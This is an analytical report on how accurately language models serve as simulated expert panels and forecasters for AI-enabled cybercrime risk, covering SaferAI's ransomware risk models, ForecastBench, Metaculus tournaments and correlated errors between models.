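For the full ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. They followed a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons and then revise alone. In each round, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For each of these 50 estimates, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and a written reason. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts)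 led an online workshop.

The workshop participants knew things that no hacking benchmark measures. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to joining the ransomware business, since the LockBit gang asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

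The simulated panel consisted of five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a different persona, which is a short description of an invented specialist. One example in the methodology paper is a "red team operator" (someone companies hire to attack their own systems) with experience at large firms and a strong interest in stealth. An older version of Claude wrote the personas.

The prompt describes the model as a world-class expert and includes the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." Claude receives no record of its earlier forecasts, so it can't think back over past mistakes as a person could, and the sentence can only work as a general instruction to be careful. The prompt also discourages round numbers and instructs the model to give a minimum and a maximum before the final estimate and to check whether the answer makes sense. SaferAI used a single round of estimates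 because a second one made little difference. One human specialist checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

### How closely the copy matched

SaferAI compared the two panels on the ransomware scenario. For the chances of completing each step, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Murray and colleagues do not specify alongside these figures whether 6% means 6% of the human estimate or six percentage points. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed most about these quantities.

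The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Human uncertainty about total harm grew for more capable AI systems, as one would expect for systems nobody has seen, but simulated uncertainty followed no clear pattern. Claude also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder puzzle than for an easier one, although the prompt stated that an AI system able to solve the harder puzzle could also solve the easier ones. Claude may have responded to how relevant each puzzle was to the step, or the difficulty ranking may have been wrong. The humans saw all the puzzles side by side, which made it easier to keep their answers consistent.

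Poor ranges can distort the result even when the best guesses are sensible. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI's method calculates the average as

$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose an attack without AI most likely costs the victim $1 million but could cost anything from $0.1 million to $10 million. The average is $2.35 million. For attackers with AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely cost to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $2 million. The average falls to $1.23 million, so AI appears to nearly halve the damage, even though the expert thought it would make the typical attack worse.

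SaferAI's results were similar. Seven of the nine risk models showed more expected harm with late-2025 AI than without AI, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies showed less harm. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, and Claude wrote that AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. That claim may partly echo the prompt, which tells the model to allow for "real-world friction" and states that AI errors make failure more likely. An insurer who trusted the result would conclude that AI had made large companies safer from ransomware. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

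### How small differences compound

An average difference of 6% can lead to a larger difference in the final estimate, because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Suppose that 200 gangs each attempt 50 attacks a year, every attack has five steps, and a successful attack costs $300,000. The table shows what happens if the human experts put the probability of each step at 50% and the simulated experts put it slightly lower.

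| Chance of completing each step | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (human estimate) | 3.1% | $94 million |
| 47% (lower by 6% of the estimate) | 2.3% | $69 million |
| 44% (lower by six percentage points) | 1.6% | $49 million |

If the 6% means percentage points, the expected loss falls by nearly half. Errors in different directions would largely cancel. If the probabilities were six points too high for three steps and six points too low for two, the attack would succeed 3.4% of the time, close to the original 3.1%. But SaferAI found that its simulated experts resembled the more conservative of its human experts, so their errors may well be in the same direction.

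The gaps in the other quantities matter more. If the simulated experts also put the number of gangs 70% lower, at 60 instead of 200, the $49 million becomes $15 million. If their number of attempts is 70% lower too, the loss falls to about $4.5 million, a twentieth of the human figure. In SaferAI's actual comparison, the two panels agreed closely on the steps, but the increase in total harm that the human experts expected could be more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. An insurer would use the estimate of total harm.

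SaferAI warns that the simulated totals may be too low, but the human totals could also be too high. The average human total lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very large losses pulled it up. On a panel of nine, one or two experts with extreme views could have that effect.

### Does agreement with experts mean accuracy?

Before using simulated experts widely, SaferAI ran four tests on them, reported in a companion paper by Quarks and colleagues and summarised in the methodology paper. The simulated experts could infer the difficulty of Cybench puzzles from their descriptions, as measured by how long the fastest human teams had taken to solve them. They generally estimated more uplift from AI systems that could solve harder puzzles. Their estimates also changed sensibly when SaferAI altered the attacker's skill or the target's defences. In the last test,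 their estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

Only the puzzle times are checkable facts. A forecaster whose harm estimates were all ten times too low would pass the next two tests.

How closely a language model matches human experts depends on which experts it is compared with. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the March 2025 pilot with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's risk models, so the two teams overlap.) The pilot's two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6, and it would have looked like a poor substitute if researchers had recruited only the second panel.

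The human estimates can't be checked against outcomes, because nobody has recorded how often gangs with a particular AI system gain administrator rights. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. This is more likely if the methods draw on the same sources. The pilot's results appeared after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so neither model could have copied the answers. But both could have learned from the security reports and articles that shaped the experts' opinions. That helps if the aim is to imitate expert opinion cheaply, but a mistake common in those reports could then appear in both the experts' and the models' estimates.

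Five personas are also far from five independent experts, and averaging their answers can't remove an error that comes from the underlying model. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different personas of the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on the two models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. In the pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the results by only 2 or 3 points.

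One such error occurred on a question meant to be about how much a paying victim hands over. The briefing stated that 30% of victims paid and that those who paid gave $550,000 on average. Four of the five personas on each model instead started from $165,000, the average over all victims. This agreement between the two panels would have looked like confirmation, but Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they clarified the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came close to the human ones.

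The two models also disagreed about the quantities that matter most for total harm. For highly capable AI, Claude Opus 4.1 expected a larger rise in the number of attackers and attempts than the human experts did, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SaferAI used, had given lower estimates than the humans for such quantities. An insurer therefore can't correct simulated experts by multiplying their answers by a fixed number. The difference between the two Claude models is also evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic's models always play down the danger of AI.

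Lorenz and Fritz provide better evidence of accuracy, on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, gave the simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked them to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the other agents' average score. This comparison avoids the circularity and shows that language models can judge other AI systems' abilities, but it doesn't test whether they can predict how many people will turn to crime or how much victims will pay. The models were less reliable at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

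Some of SaferAI's predictions could eventually be tested. One risk model predicts that gangs will carry out many more ransomware attacks that combine theft and encryption once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. They also propose registering predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a human panel that forecasts total financial losses from cybercrime. Simulated experts could answer the same question, which would allow a broader check against the actual total. But a correct forecast of the total wouldn't show that the estimated effect of AI was right, because AI systems, criminals and defences all change at once.

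### The argument from scale

The main reason to use simulated experts despite these problems is that people can't produce the estimates fast enough. One risk model took each expert up to a month of part-time work. At 50 estimates per model, nine models would require 450 estimates from each expert, or 4,050 from a panel of nine, and then a second round. AI keeps improving while the experts work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that most novices couldn't solve hard hacking challenges with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents.

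Large human studies are possible when the questions are broad. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts to compare types of AI risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Neither study required anyone to estimate every step of nine attacks at several levels of AI capability.

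SaferAI designed its method to avoid a new round of questions for every model release, which weakens the argument from scale. The experts estimate harm for a given level of benchmark performance. When a developer releases a new AI system, an analyst only has to run the benchmark and look up the matching estimates. Experts need to make new estimates when criminals or defenders change their methods, or when AI systems can solve the benchmark's hardest puzzle, because the benchmark then can't measure further progress. These changes happen often in cybercrime, but less often than model releases.

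Fast estimates are useful mainly because they allow more questions than a human panel could answer without tiring. Analysts can reword an ambiguous question, as Lorenz and Fritz did with the ransom, or find out which piece of evidence changes the answer. But speed doesn't make the estimates more accurate. If simulated experts consistently underestimate the number of attackers, another thousand estimates will repeat the error.

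Simulated experts can also help modellers relax simplifying assumptions. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* treats the quantities in its models as independent, partly to spare experts more work. But attacks may become both more frequent and more damaging once criminals see that they are profitable. Suppose there is an even chance of either 100 attacks that cost $1 million each or 300 that cost $3 million each. The expected loss is $500 million, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives only $400 million. Simulated experts could at least provide a first estimate of such links, and people could check the ones that affect the total most.

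Murray and colleagues argue that language models need only match human forecasters to be useful. On present evidence, the models' estimates are close to human experts' for the probabilities of individual steps, especially when those probabilities are near familiar baselines. The estimates diverge for counts and for AI systems much more capable than today's, where human experts are also least certain. An insurer with a month of nine experts' time should therefore use most of it to estimate the number of gangs, how often they attack and how much victims lose, and have language models draft the other estimates.

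## How accurate are AI forecasters, and are they as accurate about AI?

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from two public tests, ForecastBench and a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. Both cover a wide range of topics, including politics and economics, so an insurer still has to find out whether AI forecasters are as accurate about AI and its misuse.

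### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters see the price from ten days before their forecast is due. AI systems keep entering new rounds, but superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, when there were 39 of them.

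For market questions, the benchmark compares each forecast with the market price on the due date:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i - o_i)^2 - (m_i - o_i)^2\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast, $m_i$ is the market price and $o_i$ is the outcome. A score below zero means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. If the market gave 40% to an event that did not happen and the forecaster gave 30%, the score for that question is 0.09 − 0.16, or −0.07.

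In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then weighs their reasoning to produce the final probability. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Such a test can miss a real difference, and the institute considers its results better evidence of parity than of AI superiority.

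AI systems have a clearer lead on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute notes that looking up data and working out base rates help with these questions, and that language models are good at both.

### Objections to the parity claim

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute compares machines that keep improving with human scores from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and that teams usually beat individuals.

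The scoring method partly answers the first point. Each market forecast is scored against the market price for the same question, so forecasts from different years are roughly comparable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the scores and found −0.0173 for the superforecasters and −0.0220 for Cassi's system. The uncertainty ranges largely overlap, partly because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. When Dominus corrected for how hard it was to beat the market on the superforecasters' questions, their score changed by only 0.0006. None of this shows how well a team of superforecasters would do today. The institute promised a new human round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December.

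Good Judgment also questions whether the AI systems do much forecasting of their own. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Copying the price is hard to beat. Dominus calculates that copying the supplied price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's published scale, where higher is better and answering 50% to everything scores 50. The superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6. But of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had seen. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry that was demonstrably more accurate, not even the superforecasters, who also saw the prices.

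ForecastBench runs its own language models, without search tools, on identical questions with and without the market price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Forecasts of misuse may be similarly weak, because few platforms have a price for outcomes such as next year's ransomware losses. The insurer's model should score above 51.5, though, because it has access to the news. Nobody has published the same comparison for Cassi's system.

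### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus does not give bots a market price, although they may find one by searching the web. It also recruits human forecasters each season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring season, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it, so Good Judgment's objection about people working alone does not apply. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

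Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the teams:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{b}{h}$$

Here $b$ and $h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a single yes-or-no question.

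| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the true outcome where professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' summer lead over the bots, 0.26 points per question, was far from statistically significant. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The test could still miss a modest difference. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from the bots trailing by 4.9 points to leading by 2.4. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

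Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is like forecasting 44% where the professionals forecast 50%. An analyst therefore can't get a good forecast by taking the median of every available model.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August, though de Neufville works with a company that builds one of them. But the leading bots are specialised systems, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. In the spring cup, for example, a standard bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, and it still ranked 33rd when compared with only the 54 who had answered most of the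 questions. An insurer who asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast may therefore get a less accurate one than the leading bots would give.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with good general records have repeatedly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Participants had greatly underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the superforecasters were the furthest off.

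The most striking miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Alexander writes that in early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year, but does not name the forecasters. That September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by AI agents to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

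One such event doesn't prove that 5% was a bad forecast, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. The other misses suggest that there is a problem, though some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt it. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts on the same panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. These misses are not independent, because they all partly reflect the faster progress since 2024, which Todd and others had expected to slow.

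Forecasters have been right about some aspects of AI. Todd notes that most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project found that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks overall. But in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI reports an apparent exception that matters for misuse. The median forecast for Cybench, the hacking puzzles that SaferAI uses in its risk models, was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the forecasters' written reasons, Epoch AI suggests that many did not extend the existing trend, and that many thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

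Standard forecasting advice may make the problem worse. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That works well in the tournament, where two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved as No. For questions about AI, it may push forecasts in the wrong direction.

### Do models know what they can do?

Forecasts of misuse also depend on what AI systems can do now, and language models estimate their own abilities poorly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. All the models overestimated how often they would succeed. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve, but newer and larger models were generally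 no better at this. Among Anthropic's Claude models, however, the more capable ones did predict better.

In another experiment, models could accept or decline jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting every job earned nothing on average. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models turned down more jobs and made more money. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, and the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning for both experiments. Newer models may judge their own abilities better.

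A model that is overconfident about present tasks and underestimates future progress might overstate how much it could help a criminal today and understate how much its successor will help next year. But adjusting every forecast for these biases would be a mistake, because SaferAI's simulated experts often estimated less harm than human experts did, and Lorenz and Fritz found that models predict AI performance fairly well when they have data to work from.

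### Forecasting security incidents from the news

The large test closest to forecasting AI misuse covers all kinds of cyber incident, whether or not the attackers used AI. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI system can predict which organisations will suffer a publicly reported incident within 30 days. For each organisation, the system retrieves news articles and podcast transcripts from the previous nine months about subjects such as political conflicts and leadership changes. A small language model, Llama 2, converts the text into numbers, and a separate classifier turns these into a risk score. The researchers tested the system on incidents from 2024 and 2025. They chose Llama 2 partly because its training data ends in 2022, so it could not have learned about those incidents.

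Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen victim gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing would score 50%. Forecasts based on news alone scored 71.4%, those based on technical signs of poor security, such as misconfigured networks, scored 77.5%, and those based on both scored 81.3%. Adding news helped less for forecasts a year ahead, raising the score from 77.3% to 78.6%. The news-based system was also worse at predicting attacks by criminals than attacks by states or political activists, so it is least accurate for the attackers who matter most to a ransomware insurer.

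A system can also rank organisations well by risk without giving accurate probabilities. Victims made up 42% of the records in the study, but they are far rarer in reality. If 100 out of 100,000 organisations suffer an incident next month, a system with an accuracy of about 81% might flag 74 of them, along with about 26,000 others. About one in 350 flagged organisations would suffer an incident, compared with one in 1,000 overall. That would help an insurer decide which customers to inspect first, but it would be little help in forecasting how total losses will change.

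### Human forecasts of AI misuse

Tests on AI misuse itself have mostly involved human forecasters. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts, and the final crowd probability was 4%. No attack met the question's criteria, so the final forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0016. That score is weak evidence of foresight, because the 4% is the last figure before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack. The crowd's forecast in December would be a better test.

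An experiment in biology gives a clearer result. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025. They had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues recount in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks:

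| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The superforecasters came closest, but they still expected the rate to double. Only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about newer systems, such as the AI agents that RAND's novices used to solve hard hacking challenges.

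Forecasters therefore underestimated AI on benchmarks and overestimated it in the laboratory. An insurer can't correct both errors by raising every estimate. Forecasts of what AI systems can do probably need to go up, but forecasts of how much these abilities will help an unskilled attacker need evidence from trials with people. No AI forecaster took part in the biology survey. A model could attempt it now only if it hadn't been trained on the published results and couldn't find them by searching.

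### Did anyone forecast the attacks of autumn 2026?

The FBI says the current AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure began in October 2026 or earlier. A person or an AI system may have directly predicted a rise in such campaigns, but the closest published forecasts seem to be in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts in May and June. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, or to $31 billion if it is rapid.

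The experts therefore expected losses to grow by a fifth to a half. Their forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because losses had already doubled since 2022, and extending that trend would give about $27 billion. An annual total also can't show whether attacks increased in the autumn. Ransomware accounted for only about $32 million of the reported losses in 2025, so those losses could double without visibly changing the total. The RAND question was closer in subject, but it closed before the autumn.

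Researchers could still use the autumn rise to test AI forecasters. They would need a model whose training data ends before September and a search tool restricted to pages published before then. They could then compare the model's monthly forecasts with a trend line.

### Why misuse is harder to forecast

It takes a long time to identify a bad forecaster of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 different attacks whose real chance is 3%. There is about a one in five chance that at most one attack will happen, and the forecaster will then look well calibrated despite understating the risk threefold. Tournament questions resolve as Yes much more often, so errors in tournament forecasts show up faster.

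Attribution creates a second difficulty. For the RAND question to resolve as Yes, credible reports had to describe the attack as AI-enabled, and a government, security firm or similar body had to link it to a state. An attack that met every other condition would have counted as a No if investigators never identified the attackers, so a forecaster has to predict the investigation as well as the attack. The exact wording of a question can matter just as much. The May and June survey also asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

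Many outcomes also take months or years to establish. Fesenko and colleagues corrected the dates of nearly 30% of their incidents, usually because the database had recorded when an article appeared instead of when the attack happened. The median correction was 25 days, enough to move a December attack into the following year. Questions about large disasters take far longer to resolve. In the May and June survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If no such event happens, nobody will be able to score that forecast for 24 years, and the AI systems of 2026 will be obsolete by then.

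The most useful questions about misuse are often conditional, such as how many attacks will occur if a developer releases a new model. If the developer withholds the model, nobody can score the forecast. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect AI systems to improve gradually but think they still trail the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

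Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a developer whether releasing a system would cause more attacks. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a sharp rise in attacks if the developer releases its system and 40% if it does not. Both numbers could be right even if the release would add to attacks, because the developer may tend to hold systems back when attacks are already increasing. The institute is studying how well AI systems distinguish causation from correlation in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Success there would suggest that a model can make this distinction, though criminals may respond to a new AI system in ways that no game includes.

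## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. An insurer who doubts one model's 30% forecast can put the same question to models from two other companies and average the answers, but this helps less than asking three independent forecasters would. Error correlation measures the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. The most striking figure for forecasts is 0.77, but it partly reflects how it is calculated, so it is hard to say how much less averaging the models helps.

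### Why averaging helps only when errors differ

Suppose one model gives a doubling of ransomware losses a 20% chance, another gives it 40%, and losses do not double. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, or 0.10 on average. The averaged forecast of 30% has a squared error of only 0.09. The gain of 0.01 is exactly the average squared distance of the two forecasts from 30%, and the same holds for any set of $n$ forecasts $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$ and outcome $o$:

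$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

If both models had forecast 30%, averaging would not have helped. The gain is also measured against the average model, not the best one, and here the model that forecast 20% did better than the combined forecast.

For a larger panel and many questions, suppose that every forecaster's errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation $r$. The variance of the averaged error is then $\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)/n$, whereas $n$ independent forecasters would achieve $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth

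$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | Three forecasters count as | Ten count as | Any number count as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Long before language models, a formula by Clemen and Winkler surprised statisticians by implying that another expert usually adds very little if that expert's opinions correlate with those of the existing experts. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) discusses the formula.

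The effective number measures only the scatter of the errors. If every model overestimates by ten percentage points on average, the panel will too, whatever its size. The formula also assumes the members are equally accurate, but adding weak members can make a panel worse, as Metaculus found with its team of all 274 bots.

### Three models on 568 questions

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 568 yes-or-no questions, which Metaculus had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro provided each question's title and background and asked for only a probability, with no reasoning. Spiro then subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each probability and correlated these signed errors between models. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and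 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

Because some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3. But 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models this correlated, and three of them are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

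All three models also overestimated the chance of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points. Cautious answers near 50%, rather than a shared belief about the world, could explain much of this bias. If 35% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would overestimate by 15 points on average. The models were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 against 0.084. They are a poor guide to the leading forecasting systems of late 2026, which search for news and reason at length.

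Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts over the following months, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The best estimate was that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters are also probably less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot, so models may influence other people more.

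### How the shared outcome inflates the correlation

Spiro's measure shares a problem with every comparison of signed errors on yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% was too high. Any two forecasters' errors therefore tend to be correlated, even if their forecasts are unrelated.

An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that two forecasts are independent of each other and of the outcome, as if two random number generators had produced them. The errors $p_1-o$ and $p_2-o$ then share only the outcome $o$, and their correlation is

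$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(o)}{\text{Var}(o)+\text{Var}(p)}$$

Suppose two random number generators forecast a set of events, and 35% of the events happen, close to the share in Metaculus' spring tournament. The variance of the outcome is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. If each generator's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04. The correlation between the two generators' errors is then 0.2275/0.2675, or about 0.85, which is higher than the correlation for Spiro's models. Three such generators would count as only 1.1 forecasters.

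The formula for the effective number is correct here. Averaging Spiro's models would reduce their scatter only a little, because averaging can't make an uncertain event predictable. But a low effective number doesn't show that the forecasters think alike, and an error correlation of 0.77 doesn't prove that they share a bias.

Spiro's other results suggest that two models' probabilities for the same question typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points. This is the root mean square difference implied by the models' Brier scores, leans and error correlations. If one model gave the insurer 30%, another might well have given 55%, so a forecast from a single model is very noisy.

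The comparison with people is also doubtful. Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, but these come from an earlier paper and were not calculated on the same questions. On Spiro's measure, correlations that low would be hard to reach unless the forecasters nearly knew the answers. Economists are a better comparison, because their errors are also measured against a shared outcome. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied forecasts by American professionals since 1968. Averaging many forecasters lowered the squared error to only about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60% for inflation. Under the equal-correlation model behind the effective number, these percentages equal the error correlations, 0.8 and 0.6. The three language models' errors therefore seem about as correlated as those of three economists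 forecasting growth, although economists forecast quantities, not yes-or-no events.

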